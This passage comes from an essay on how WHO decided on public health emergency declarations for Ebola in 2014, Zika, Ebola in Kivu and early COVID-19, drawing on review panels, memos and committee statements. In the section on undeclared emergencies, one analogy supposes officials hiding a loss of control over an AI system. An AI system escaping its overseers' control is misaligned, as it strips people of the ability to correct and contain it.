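| September | The United States pledges troops and money | Over 6,500 cases, about 3,000 deaths |

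Counted from 23 March, the decision delay was 138 days. *Toward a Common Secure Future* (Gostin, Tomori and colleagues, 2016) similarly puts it at "four-and-a-half months". It was probably longer than the detection delay, which was about three months. The proposal reached Geneva in Manga's message after 73 days. The decision took another 65 days, during which reported cases roughly quadrupled.

On 10 June, Chan's own officials told her in a memo that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau. That makes it hard to accept her later statement that the first sign of a possible global emergency came in late July, when a man dying of Ebola flew from Liberia to Nigeria.

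The treaty's wording was not much of an obstacle either. Siedner and colleagues argue that the definition of a PHEIC makes WHO wait until a disease has crossed a border, and they want a country's need for outside help to count as a primary condition. But on spread, the definition requires only a risk to other states, and Ebola had crossed two borders well before June. By then three countries with weak health systems were facing the largest Ebola outbreak on record. It is hard to see which of the three conditions Chan could have thought was unmet.

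### The messages of June 2014

Sylvie Briand, who headed WHO's department for pandemic and epidemic diseases, answered Manga on 5 June. She saw a declaration as a last resort that would do little against the virus and could hurt the affected states, and suggested that diplomacy might work better for now.

Five days later Briand, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others sent Chan the memo about Mali and its neighbours. They advised that declaring an emergency, or even convening the committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act". This advice went well beyond Briand's email. Under the rules, an affected state may argue its case before the committee but cannot stop it from meeting. By not convening the committee, WHO gave the governments much more protection than the rules did, and lost two months in which outside experts might have disagreed with its staff.

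The AP also reported worries about mining and about the hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, which fell in October that year. The evidence on mining is mostly about Guinea's government. Its health ministry shared figures only for confirmed cases, not suspected or probable ones. Formenty wrote in a trip report that it did so to "minimize artificially" the outbreak and reassure foreigners working in the mines. A government spokesman told the AP that Guinea had never tried to hide anything. The AP's shorter version, Global News' *Emails*, presents mining as one of WHO's own reasons for holding off, but neither version quotes messages that go that far.

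WHO rejected this interpretation. Its spokeswoman Margaret Harris said that "political considerations did not play a role", according to CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*, and that reporters had misread the documents. Given the words "hostile act", this denial is not very convincing. Still, the messages show only what Chan's advisers told her and that she then waited, not what she thought. She declined the AP's requests for an interview.

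Briand defended the advice, telling the AP that for a developing country an emergency declaration is "sort of a death warrant you're signing". She was partly right. After the declaration, more than 40 countries restricted travel or trade beyond what WHO recommended, according to the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, and the affected countries had trouble getting staff and supplies in. Very few of these countries told WHO about their restrictions, and some gave no justification when asked. Stocking said in *Global health response to crises needs reform* (2015), a news report in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, that such bans "frighten people out of declaring".

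Waiting did not spare these economies, which weakens Briand's argument. By early 2015, the World Bank expected the three countries to lose US$1.6 billion of economic growth that year, about 12% of their combined output. Nobody has cleanly separated the damage caused by the disease from the damage caused by the restrictions, but a larger epidemic made both worse.

### Did the criticism of 2009 cause the delay?

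A popular explanation for the delay is that WHO, having been accused of overreacting to influenza in 2009, feared the same accusation over Ebola. The NZ Herald reported the strongest form of this claim, with health experts saying that people had died because WHO "was scared to sound the alarm" after 2009. The newspaper was covering the second big review. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and Harvard University's Global Health Institute had set up its panel of 19 experts. According to the newspaper, internal memos seen by the panel showed that WHO feared criticism if the outbreak turned out to be mild, as influenza had in 2009.

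The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel gave less prominence to the earlier criticism over H1N1. Its final report includes that criticism in a long list of reasons for the delay, along with fear of confronting governments, worry about trade, poor data and the absence of any warning level below a PHEIC. The panel did not rank them. In its interim report in May 2015, as quoted by Medical Xpress (2015), the panel had still found it "unclear" why the warnings of May to July 2014 produced no adequate response.

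Some circumstantial evidence supports the claim. Chan and Fukuda had both been at the centre of the influenza dispute and presumably remembered it, and in 2014 Fukuda co-signed the memo that advised against a declaration. But none of the messages that the AP quotes mentions 2009. The officials wrote about offending governments and damaging economies, which would have worried them even without the influenza dispute.

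WHO was still willing to declare emergencies. In May 2014, three months before the Ebola declaration, Chan declared a PHEIC over the international spread of polio (Soghaier, Saeed and Zaman, 2015, *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014*). Polio was an easier case because WHO had been working to eradicate it for decades, a good vaccine existed, and nobody was likely to accuse Chan of inventing the threat. The polio declaration therefore suggests that she wasn't generally afraid to declare emergencies, but she may still have feared overstating a new outbreak of uncertain size.

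Several other causes have better documentation.

**Earlier outbreaks had stayed small.** Health workers had brought every previous Ebola outbreak under control within 18 weeks, and the largest had killed fewer than 300 people. Most had been in rural areas. In March, an official who had seen this pattern could reasonably expect it again. By June there was little reason to, because this outbreak had already lasted longer than the earlier ones, broken the record for cases and reached a capital city. Precedent therefore explains the first 73 days of the delay much better than the last 65.

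**WHO had cut the staff who deal with outbreaks.** Its budget shrank after the financial crisis of 2008, and the AP reported that its outbreak department lost about 20% of its staff in 2013. Gostin and colleagues say that WHO had cut nearly two-thirds of its emergency response unit, presumably counting a different group of staff. The core outbreak team in the regional office for Africa had fewer than ten people. WHO was also dealing with polio, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) and two strains of avian influenza. At a meeting in Geneva on 2 June, the scientist Stéphane Hugonnet called WHO "overwhelmed with outbreaks".

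**The regional and country offices were close to governments.** Oyewale Tomori, a former WHO staff member who sat on the Ebola Emergency Committee, told the AP that WHO tended to reward people who deferred to local authorities. Marc Poncin, MSF's head of mission in Guinea, said WHO officials there kept contradicting MSF's warnings, which pleased a government that "didn't want to frighten investors".

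Small teams and bad data explain why WHO was slow to understand and fight the epidemic, but they do little to explain why it waited to declare an emergency after 10 June, when Chan had the essential facts in a memo. WHO seems to have waited mostly out of deference to the affected governments, sincere worry about their economies, and a belief that a declaration would do little good. The memory of 2009 may well have made it more receptive to those arguments.

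### What the two panels proposed

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel called the delays in declaring the emergency "significant and unjustifiable". It wrote that the situation had required "independent and courageous decision-making" by the Director-General and her staff, which was absent in the early months. Experienced staff in the field and at headquarters had sent warnings, but the panel thought that either these never reached senior leaders or the leaders did not recognize their significance. The memo of 10 June shows that warnings did reach senior leaders, at least in the last two months before the declaration.

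The panel's main proposal on declarations was an intermediate alert level below a PHEIC. WHO could use it to engage other countries earlier, and the Emergency Committee would meet at that stage instead of waiting for a suspected full emergency. The panel also wanted deadlines for decisions and a list of experts whom WHO had cleared in advance.

Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) objected that the Director-General could already draw attention to an outbreak without declaring a PHEIC. The events of 2014 partly support this objection. WHO held a press conference in April and raised the epidemic to grade 3 in July, but neither brought much help. An extra alert level is useful only if ministers respond to it, and nobody had tested whether they would.

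On the other hand, Briand might have agreed to an intermediate alert. She objected to the harm that a PHEIC and its recommendations could do, and a milder warning without recommendations would have been easier to defend. Guinea probably would not have seen it that way, since WHO officials feared that even a committee meeting would cause offence.

Siedner and colleagues argued that WHO could introduce levels of emergency without changing the treaty, because the Director-General already had wide discretion and could use it to declare "graduated PHEICs". These would range from a dangerous local outbreak, such as Ebola in June 2014, to a clear global threat, such as SARS. They accepted that this would produce declarations for outbreaks that never became disasters. They thought a mistaken early declaration would do less harm than a late one, but they did not estimate how often WHO could be wrong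 before governments stopped listening.

The Harvard and LSHTM panel attributed the late alarm to the Director-General, who decides whether to declare an emergency. Its report, *Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015), was especially critical of WHO, and Harvard Gazette's *An indictment of Ebola response* (2015) calls it scathing. The report recommended moving the decision from the Director-General to a standing emergency committee, "transparent and politically protected". It also recommended that WHO praise countries that report outbreaks quickly, publicly name those that delay, and confront governments that close borders without scientific grounds.

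In June 2014 the outside experts could not advise a declaration, because only Chan could convene them and she did not. A standing committee with its own calendar would have fixed that, and would presumably have discussed Ebola by May. It would still have relied on WHO and on Guinea's incomplete figures, and its members might have been as worried about trade as Briand was. But they would have had to publicly defend any refusal to advise a declaration, whereas the June memo stayed secret for nine months.

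### Earlier declaration and earlier response

Matthieu Kamwa, a former WHO representative in the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the AP that sounding the alarm sooner would have saved lives. Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, was much less sure. He said that after the 2014 declaration many governments restricted travel instead of sending the help people expect, and "the overall response slowed down". Aylward was defending his employer, but the dates support part of what he said.

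The US government took nearly six weeks after the declaration to commit US$750 million and 3,000 military personnel. Siedner and colleagues calculate that deaths rose in the meantime from under 1,000 to about 3,000, and cases from about 1,100 to over 6,500. Their starting figure for cases seems to leave out suspected and probable ones, so the growth in cases was less steep than it looks. *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines* attributes the eventual mobilisation to a growing fear that the epidemic could leave Africa. In September the UN Security Council declared the epidemic a threat to international peace and security, and the UN set up a special mission to fight it. The PHEIC may have made these decisions easier, but it clearly did not cause them on its own.

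Modellers have estimated what faster provision of treatment beds and isolation would have achieved, but not what an earlier declaration would have. The most useful estimate is in *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone* (2015), by Adam Kucharski and colleagues. They fitted a transmission model to case reports from twelve districts between June 2014 and February 2015, then reran it without the treatment beds added during the epidemic. The results suggested that the beds had prevented about 56,600 infections (range 48,300 to 84,500), including infections that would have gone unreported. If the same beds had opened one month earlier, they would have prevented about 12,500 more.

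The estimate assumes that a patient in a treatment bed stops infecting people at home. It also assumes that the effect of beds can be separated from other changes at the time, such as safer burials and people's growing caution around the sick. If people became careful because they saw their neighbours dying, earlier beds might have delayed that caution and so reduced the gain.

Projections made during the epidemic deserve more suspicion. In September 2014 Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected up to 1.4 million cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. In the same model, delaying a large increase in isolation by one month, from late September to late October, roughly tripled the peak number of new cases a day. The true total for the whole epidemic was about a fiftieth of the 1.4 million. Because the response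 and people's behaviour both changed, the lower total does not refute the projection, but the projection cannot be used to count the lives lost to the delay.

Doubling the 12,500 to estimate the effect of the two-month delay after 4 June would assume that declaring two months sooner would have opened every bed two months sooner. Sierra Leone had confirmed its first case only in late May, and donors would have had to build clinics there for patients who had not yet fallen ill. An earlier declaration could have saved thousands of people if governments acted in September partly because of the PHEIC, but it might have done little to make them act sooner if they acted because the epidemic had become frightening. It seems likelier to me that the PHEIC had some influence than none at all, but we can't tell from the models.

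Nigeria shows how much a country can do by responding fast, without waiting for WHO. The traveller from Liberia arrived in late July, before the PHEIC. Nigerian health workers isolated patients, traced their contacts and stopped the outbreak in a little over a month, after 20 cases and 8 deaths. They relied on a working public health system, which Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea largely lacked.

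### What changed in 2015 and 2016

After the 2009 influenza pandemic, Harvey Fineberg's committee recommended a US$100 million contingency fund and a reserve of emergency health workers. Governments endorsed the committee's report in 2011 but created neither. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel thought the world would have been in "a far better position" in 2014 if governments had carried out the committee's recommendations. Their inaction was arguably more damaging than any nervousness about false alarms left over from 2009.

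The fund came first, in May 2015, when the World Health Assembly created the Contingency Fund for Emergencies. The target was again US$100 million, and the Director-General could spend the money at her own discretion. But the money had to come from voluntary contributions, and the same Assembly refused Chan's request for a 5% increase in the regular dues that countries pay to WHO.

All four international commissions that studied the epidemic also wanted WHO to merge its outbreak and humanitarian teams into one emergency centre. In May 2016 the Assembly approved something close to this, the WHO Health Emergencies Programme, with a single budget, a single chain of command from Geneva to the country offices, and an independent oversight committee. Earlier that year WHO had introduced outside evaluations of how well countries can detect and handle outbreaks, though countries may decline them.

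The rules for declaring an emergency hardly changed. WHO referred the proposal for an intermediate alert level to a Review Committee that met from August 2015, but the PHEIC still had a single level when COVID-19 appeared. Member states took up the question again in the 2024 amendments. The Director-General kept the sole power to convene the Emergency Committee and to declare an emergency, and governments that imposed unjustified travel bans still faced no penalty. In 2016, a country had much the same reasons to keep quiet about an outbreak as Guinea had in 2014.

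## Zika and Ebola in Kivu, 2016 to 2019: the same criteria, opposite decisions

Eighteen months after her late declaration on Ebola, Margaret Chan declared a PHEIC over clusters of birth defects and nerve disease. Scientists suspected a link to the Zika virus but had not shown one. Her successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, faced a much better understood danger when Ebola broke out in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) in 2018. He declined three times to declare an emergency and declared one only at the fourth meeting of the Emergency Committee, nearly a year after the outbreak became known. Both Directors-General followed their committees' advice, and both committees were supposed to apply the same three-part definition.

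### An emergency over a suspected link

Zika spreads mainly through mosquito bites and usually causes a mild illness or none. By early 2016, 25 countries in the Americas had reported cases. Doctors in some affected areas were also seeing unusually high numbers of babies with microcephaly (an abnormally small head, often with brain damage) and patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome (in which the immune system attacks the nerves). WHO and its regional office had issued an alert about these disorders two months earlier.

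The committee met by teleconference on 1 February 2016 and took less than four hours to advise a declaration, which Chan made the same day. According to HospiMedica International's *Zika Virus Declared a Global Public Health Emergency* (2016), the experts strongly suspected that infection during pregnancy caused microcephaly. Nobody had proved it, and WHO asked for research to settle the question. The emergency formally concerned the clusters of disorders, and the committee did not consider Zika infection on its own to be a PHEIC.

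A woman infected early in pregnancy gives birth many months later, so during a wait for proof, thousands more women might have been infected without knowing that they should avoid mosquitoes or postpone a trip. The treaty requires only a likelihood of harm, and a strong suspicion of brain damage in newborns fits that standard fairly well.

In April 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention concluded that Zika infection during pregnancy does cause microcephaly and other severe brain defects. WHO's *Zika Virus IHR Emergency Committee* records that the committee, chaired by David Heymann, met five times before Chan ended the emergency on 18 November 2016. The virus was still spreading, but researchers had largely explained its link to the birth defects, and the lack of an explanation had been the main reason for treating the clusters as extraordinary. If researchers had traced the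 defects to another cause, critics would probably have called the declaration a false alarm.

### Three refusals

The Congolese health ministry notified WHO of Ebola in North Kivu province on 1 August 2018, and health workers soon found cases in neighbouring Ituri. Armed groups were fighting in the area, and many residents distrusted the contact-tracing teams. But the responders had an experimental vaccine, which they gave to each patient's contacts and to the contacts of those contacts. Health workers had no such vaccine to offer at scale in West Africa in 2014.

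| Committee meeting | Reported toll | PHEIC? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2018 | 216 cases, 139 deaths | No | The response was strong and fast |
| 12 April 2019 | No figure in WHO's statement | No | A declaration would bring "no added benefit" |
| 14 June 2019 | 2,108 cases, 1,411 deaths | No | Formal recommendations would not improve the response |
| 17 July 2019 | 2,512 cases | Yes | The outbreak required a coordinated international response |

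At the first meeting, WHO rated the risk of spread as very high within the DRC and the region but low for the world. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* attributed the committee's refusal primarily to "the strength and tempo of current response operations". But WHO's *Statement on the October 2018 meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2018) reports that the committee also said the situation would probably deteriorate significantly unless the government, WHO and their partners intensified the response, and that the entire international community should support them. The refusal is puzzling because this advice is hard to distinguish from saying that the outbreak needed a coordinated international response, which is one of the conditions for a PHEIC.

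Pressure for a declaration grew over the winter. In February 2019 a group of public health and legal experts wrote in *The Lancet* that a PHEIC would be a "clarion call" for political, financial and technical support, according to the O'Neill Institute (2019), a health law centre at Georgetown University. In April the committee refused again. It was deeply concerned about rising transmission in some areas and called for "substantial, immediate and sustained" extra money, but saw no added benefit in declaring an emergency (WHO, 2019). Rebecca Katz and Alexandra Phelan, specialists in global health security and law, said they were disappointed (Newswise, *Global Health Security, Law Experts React to WHO Decision to Not Declare*, 2019).

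In June the virus crossed into Uganda. Until then the committee had treated spread beyond the DRC's neighbours as unlikely, without explaining why that mattered. The treaty refers to risk to "other States", which include Uganda. At WHO's *Emergency Committee press conference* (2019) on 14 June, the acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, accepted that the Ugandan cases were international spread and that the outbreak was extraordinary. But he said it did not meet all three criteria, because "the ongoing response would not be enhanced by formal temporary recommendations".

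Journalists pressed Aavitsland on how divided the committee had been. He said members had expressed differing views, but these committees do not vote and everyone had agreed on the final statement. Readers therefore could not tell from the statement how many members had wanted a declaration.

### Would a declaration have helped?

Aavitsland's reasoning had some merit. By June the committee had already given most of the advice that a PHEIC's non-binding recommendations would have contained: improve screening at borders, work with local communities, approve vaccines in neighbouring countries and avoid restricting travel or trade. Repeating that advice as part of a PHEIC declaration might well have changed nothing in a clinic in Butembo, one of the worst-affected cities.

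A declaration might also have done harm. Many countries had restricted travel or trade during the West African epidemic, and the committee worried about "unintended consequences" of another declaration. About 15,000 people a day crossed the border between Rwanda and the Congolese city of Goma, a base for the response. If Rwanda had closed the border, Goma would have lost trade and many people would have crossed by unofficial paths where nobody checked for fever. The fear of border closures was therefore partly about controlling Ebola, not purely political.

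A reporter asked Aavitsland why he would not use a declaration to bring in donations. WHO needed US$98 million for February to July, had received less than half of it, and had already cut back its preparations in neighbouring countries. Aavitsland replied that declaring an emergency to raise funds would be "a misuse of the instrument", and that the deaths in the DRC were reason enough for donors to pay. The strongest part of this defence is that if WHO declared a PHEIC whenever it ran short of money, governments would learn to read later PHEICs as appeals for funds.

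WHO's advisory group on infectious hazards also thought the critics had misunderstood what a PHEIC was for. Johan Giesecke, a Swedish epidemiologist, explained the designation in *The Lancet* on the group's behalf and stressed that the Director-General decides whether to declare one, according to KFF's *Opinion Piece Clarifies Role Of Public Health Emergency Of International Concern Designation*.

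Lawyers objected that the treaty contains no added-benefit test. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trade Traffic and Future International Health Regulations* said that aid agencies and public health officials criticised the refusals, but that international law experts were especially critical. Phelan told Newswise (2019) in June that it was "surprising how the Emergency Committee reached its conclusion" after it had accepted that the event was extraordinary.

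The lawyers' reading fits the text better. Under the definition, the question is whether an event may require a coordinated international response, not whether a declaration would improve the response already under way. The committee effectively answered the second question instead of the first. The answers can differ, because an outbreak with hundreds of foreign responders, a UN coordinator and a large funding gap requires international coordination even if a declaration would add little to it.

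Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider the risk of "interference with international traffic" when judging an event. The committee's defenders could cite this provision, but it does not make fear of border closures a reason against declaring an emergency. Under Annex 2, the risk of travel or trade restrictions is a reason for a state such as the DRC to notify WHO of an outbreak. It would be odd if the same risk were also a reason for WHO not to declare an emergency.

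None of this shows that a declaration in October 2018 would have shortened the outbreak. The committee may have judged the effects of a declaration correctly even if it was wrong about the law.

### What had changed by 17 July

Tedros reconvened the committee a month after the June meeting. Gostin (2019), a Georgetown health lawyer who welcomed the declaration, wrote that a case in Goma prompted the meeting. An infected man who was not on any list of known contacts had travelled from Beni by bus and motorbike. He went to a health facility in Goma, where staff confirmed Ebola within an hour, and he later died. Goma, a provincial capital on the Rwandan border, has an airport with international flights.

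WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019) gives several other reasons for concern:

- The virus had returned to Beni, which had 46% of the cases in the previous three weeks and had earlier seeded outbreaks elsewhere.
- Attackers had murdered two community health workers the week before.
- A trader who later died of Ebola had travelled to Uganda and back.
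- Donors had still not sent enough money or staff, although the committee had asked for both.
- Vaccine was so short that health workers had to use smaller doses.

The committee now said that the outbreak required a coordinated international response and therefore met the conditions for a PHEIC. Tedros declared one that day, 350 days after the Congolese notification. The delay in West Africa had been 138 days.

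Much had stayed the same, however. WHO rated the risk as very high in the region and low for the world, as it had nine months earlier. Health workers were finding about 80 new cases a week, roughly the same rate as in the month before, and WHO thought transmission had become less intense even as the virus reached new places. In Goma, teams were at work within 72 hours and had vaccinated 75 contacts, and nobody else in the city had fallen ill by the time of the meeting.

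The Goma case is also hard to reconcile with the reason Aavitsland gave in June. It was new evidence of the risk of international spread, which the committee had already accepted. The condition the committee had judged unmet was the need for a coordinated response, though the outbreak had needed one all along. The new temporary recommendations mostly repeated the June advice, so the committee had not found measures that only a PHEIC could authorise. Its concerns now also included the shortage of money, which Aavitsland had ruled out as a reason for declaring.

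Members had most likely changed their minds about whether declaring would do more good than harm. A case in a border city with an airport made a wider epidemic easier to imagine, and eleven months of appeals without a declaration had not filled the funding gap. These were sensible reasons to change the decision, but a government that knew only the treaty's definition could not have predicted the change. The committee also felt obliged to add that the declaration did not reflect on the response team's performance.

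In October 2019, the committee advised keeping the emergency in force. UN News reported 3,114 confirmed cases and 2,123 deaths that month in *UN Committee says Ebola in DR Congo still an international public health emergency*.

### A study of 66 statements

Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency*, tested whether this inconsistency was unique to Kivu. They collected the official statement on WHO's website from every Emergency Committee meeting since the revised treaty took effect in 2007. The 66 statements covered nine events: the 2009 influenza pandemic, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), polio, Ebola in West Africa, Zika, yellow fever, two Ebola outbreaks in the DRC, and COVID-19. Polio accounted for 22 of the statements.

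For each statement, they recorded which of the three conditions the committee had cited, openly or by implication, and the words it used. They separately noted other factors that seemed to influence the advice, such as gaps in knowledge about the disease, an upcoming mass gathering, a threat to the eradication of a disease, or a difficult setting for the response.

Committees often failed to say which conditions an event met. When they did say, they interpreted the conditions differently from one event to the next:

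| Condition | Counted towards a declaration | Treated differently |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary event | Influenza in 2009 and Zika, partly because scientists knew so little about them | MERS, also a new and poorly understood virus, which the committee never called extraordinary |
| Risk of international spread | Polio, partly because of the coming hajj | MERS, where the committee did not treat the hajj as adding to the risk |
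| Need for a coordinated response | Influenza, polio and Ebola in West Africa, which needed coordination | An earlier Ebola outbreak in the DRC in 2018, because the existing response was already "rapid and comprehensive" |

The sharpest contrast with Zika is yellow fever in 2016. The yellow fever committee said that the disease threatened other countries and needed more international support, yet advised against a declaration. A few months earlier, the Zika committee had supported a declaration in its first statement without explicitly mentioning any of the three conditions. A committee considered MERS ten times between 2013 and 2015 and never recommended declaring a PHEIC, although an outbreak in South Korea infected 186 people and killed 38.

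Some of the differences may come from how committees wrote their statements. Mullen and colleagues left out press conferences, where chairs and Directors-General often explained more. In her summary of the first Zika meeting, Chan wrote that she had convened the experts because of the "continuing spread" of the virus in Latin America and the Caribbean (reprinted by Global & Disaster Medicine in *On the first meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee*, 2016). She was clearly thinking about international spread, even though the committee's statement did not mention it. Gostin, who co-authored the study, had also publicly welcomed the Kivu declaration. Still, anyone can check the wording of the statements, and a government deciding how to respond to an outbreak has little else to go on.

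Nine committees of different experts will also inevitably show some inconsistency when they apply a definition with no numbers in it. The Kivu refusals are harder to excuse this way, because they concerned one outbreak and the committee had conceded by June that two of the three conditions were met.

### What the absence of an alarm means

A decision not to declare an emergency also gives governments information. If WHO declared one whenever an outbreak met the definition, a health minister in Kenya could take the lack of a declaration as evidence that an outbreak did not meet it. But if the committee also weighs the effects of a declaration, the minister has to consider that the outbreak may meet the definition and that the committee may have held back because it feared border closures.

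Suppose a committee reviews 100 outbreaks and 40 of them meet the definition of an emergency. If WHO declares all 40, a minister can infer that none of the other 60 is an emergency. If WHO declares only 20 of the 40 because it expects declaring the rest to do harm, 80 outbreaks go undeclared and 20 of those meet the definition. An undeclared outbreak then has a one in four chance of being an emergency, and the minister can't calculate that chance without knowing how often WHO holds back. Officials watching for an AI emergency would create the same doubt if they sometimes kept quiet about a loss of control over an AI system for fear of causing panic in the financial markets.

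Mullen and colleagues want committees to judge only the technical evidence and to state, for each condition, whether the event meets it and why. They would deal with unjustified travel bans separately from the decision to declare an emergency. They also recommend writing guidelines for interpreting the conditions and adding legal experts to the committees, which had not included any specialists in global health law.

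Explaining each condition would take little effort and would probably have exposed the gap in the June 2019 reasoning. Asking experts to ignore the consequences is less realistic. People who expect a declaration to close a border and hamper the response will be reluctant to advise one, and if the rules forbid them to say so, they may find fault with the evidence instead. WHO could let them say publicly both whether the outbreak meets the definition and whether declaring an emergency would help. The minister in Kenya would then have the information she needs. But every government inclined to close its border would also learn that WHO's experts considered the outbreak an emergency, so a committee that wanted to avoid closures might gain very little by advising against the declaration.

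## COVID-19: the week between two committee meetings, and the month after

Tedros declared a PHEIC over a new coronavirus on 30 January 2020, 30 days after officials in the Chinese city of Wuhan announced an unexplained pneumonia. A declaration had taken 138 days for Ebola in West Africa and 350 days for Ebola in Kivu. But the coronavirus spread much faster than Ebola, so each week of delay did more harm. The Emergency Committee had already met on 22 and 23 January and had split evenly. By the time it met again, confirmed cases in China had risen almost fourteenfold. Most governments then did little about the disease, later named COVID-19, until March.

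### The first 22 days

Hospitals in Wuhan were admitting COVID-19 patients by mid-December. On 30 December the city's health commission sent them two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin, and the press reported the story within a day. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December in three ways: its surveillance system picked up a translated news report, health officials in Taiwan wrote to ask about it, and WHO's office in China read the commission's public bulletin describing 27 cases. This chronology comes from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021). Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the panel.

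WHO moved quickly at first. It asked China for details on 1 January, formally requested verification on 3 January and alerted every government on 5 January. The 2005 revision allowed WHO to use reports from outside the affected government, and that provision worked much as intended here.

The next step, convening the committee, took longer. Thailand confirmed on 13 January that a traveller from Wuhan was infected, and Japan reported a case three days later. On 20 January Chinese experts said on national television that the virus was passing between people and had infected health workers. On 21 January a WHO spokesman told a UN briefing in Geneva that there were 278 confirmed cases worldwide, according to UNOG. Tedros convened the committee for 22 January. By the time it first met, 22 of the 30 days of decision delay had passed, although much of the later argument concerns the remaining eight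 days.

During those weeks, WHO told countries that the virus could possibly spread between people. The Independent Panel thought WHO could have told them to assume that it did, because respiratory infections usually spread that way. Toole (2021) is harsher, saying that WHO received information about person-to-person transmission in early January and was slow to pass the warning on.

### What the committee knew

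The committee met by teleconference under Didier Houssin, a French physician, and heard from officials of China, Japan, Thailand and South Korea. By the end of the second day, according to WHO, it had the following information:

- China had confirmed 557 cases, a quarter of them severe, and 17 deaths. WHO gave the share of deaths as 4%, although 17 out of 557 is 3%.
- By a preliminary estimate, each infected person infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others.
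- Chinese officials had found fourth-generation cases in Wuhan, meaning infections four steps along a chain from person to person, and second-generation cases elsewhere.
- South Korea, Japan, Thailand and Singapore had reported cases linked to the outbreak, though Singapore's was still only a possible one.
- Wuhan and nearby cities had closed their public transport.

The estimate of transmission covered a wide range. One case would lead to about 5 new cases in the fifth round of infection at the lower figure and about 98 at the higher one. But both figures were above 1, so the outbreak would keep growing unless something stopped it.

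At the press briefing on 22 January, a journalist from *Science* said the outbreak already seemed to meet the conditions for a PHEIC and asked Houssin whether the committee was waiting for a third generation of infections (Rev, *World Health Organization Coronavirus Update Transcript*, 2020). Houssin replied that the members could not judge severity and transmissibility because the information from China was still too imprecise. WHO staff said at the same briefing that they knew of no third or fourth generation. Chinese officials reported a fourth generation the next day, and the committee split again.

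Half the members wanted a declaration because cases were rising, according to Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020). The others pointed to the small number of cases abroad and to China's aggressive containment efforts, according to a news report on techyes. Neither reason fits the treaty well. The definition requires a risk to other states, and several already had cases. The lockdown of Wuhan might have contained the virus, but sealing off a city of millions also showed that the outbreak was extraordinary.

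Michael Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, told reporters that an infected person crossing a border might not be enough for a declaration, and that it could matter whether that person then infected others. He also asked whether formal recommendations would add anything to what countries were already doing, the same question that had delayed the Kivu declaration.

### A consensus that the treaty does not require

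Youngmee Jee, an infectious disease specialist in Seoul, was one of the committee's fifteen members. In *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020), she writes that the first meeting ended without a declaration because one requires consensus among the members, and they had none.

The treaty contains no such rule, and Tedros could have declared an emergency on 23 January with the support of half his advisers. If other members shared Jee's understanding, each half of the committee believed it could block the other. This favoured the members who wanted to wait, because without agreement there was no declaration.

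Tedros seems to have wanted broader support. On 22 January he said he took the decision extremely seriously and needed more information. He then travelled to Beijing to meet President Xi Jinping, and reconvened the committee when he returned. A reporter later asked why he had needed to go if China was being transparent. He answered that first-hand information was important and that he had visited other countries during outbreaks too.

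Jee also describes the test for a declaration as the four questions of Annex 2, which are meant for governments deciding whether to notify WHO. Ryan similarly mixed the two tests when he spoke to reporters. This confusion can't have caused the delay by itself, because the Wuhan outbreak would easily have passed the Annex 2 test. But it suggests that the people involved did not agree on what question they were answering.

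### The complaint about a yes-or-no alarm

Several members thought it was too early for a PHEIC "given its restrictive and binary nature". A member who considered the outbreak serious, but not yet a global emergency, had to choose between WHO's highest alert and no alert. Although all the members agreed that the situation was urgent, governments heard that WHO had decided not to declare an emergency. The committee therefore asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, as the panel led by Barbara Stocking had done after Ebola.

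The complaint is reasonable, but the committee had already partly addressed it. On 23 January it issued what was in substance an intermediate alert without a name, telling all countries to expect imported cases and prepare for containment, with active surveillance, patient isolation and contact tracing. It repeated this advice almost word for word with the declaration a week later. A name might have brought the advice more attention, but ministers who ignored the highest alarm in February seem unlikely to have acted on a middle one in January.

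The committee repeated its request on 30 January and asked WHO to find a way to meet it without renegotiating the treaty. Member states later did renegotiate the treaty, but the new level they created in 2024 is above the PHEIC, not below it.

### What had changed by 30 January

WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020) gives the figures that the committee saw a week later:

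| | 23 January | 30 January |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases in China | 557 | 7,711 |
| Deaths in China | 17 | 170 |
| Other countries reporting cases | 4 | 18 |
| Other countries with spread between people | None mentioned | 3 |

China had another 12,167 suspected cases. The committee heard of 83 cases outside China, only seven of them in people who had not travelled there. Other figures from the same day differ slightly, presumably because reports were still arriving. PAHO's *WHO declares Public Health Emergency on novel coronavirus* (2020) gives 82 cases, while Tedros told reporters that there were 98 and that the virus had spread between people in Germany, Japan, Vietnam and the United States.

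Much of the rise in reported Chinese cases between 23 and 30 January probably came from testing people who were already ill. If each patient infected 2.5 others and each round of infection took about a week, the 557 cases reported by 23 January would have produced about 1,400 new ones by 30 January. China reported more than five times that number. The outbreak was therefore probably already far larger than 557 cases when the committee met on 23 January.

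This time the members agreed "almost unanimously", Houssin said at the briefing (Rev's *Transcript*, 2020). He gave three reasons: cases in China had increased, more countries were affected, and some governments had taken "questionable measures" against travellers. In Kivu, fear of such measures had counted against a declaration. Now governments were imposing them without one, and Houssin said a declaration would help WHO challenge them.

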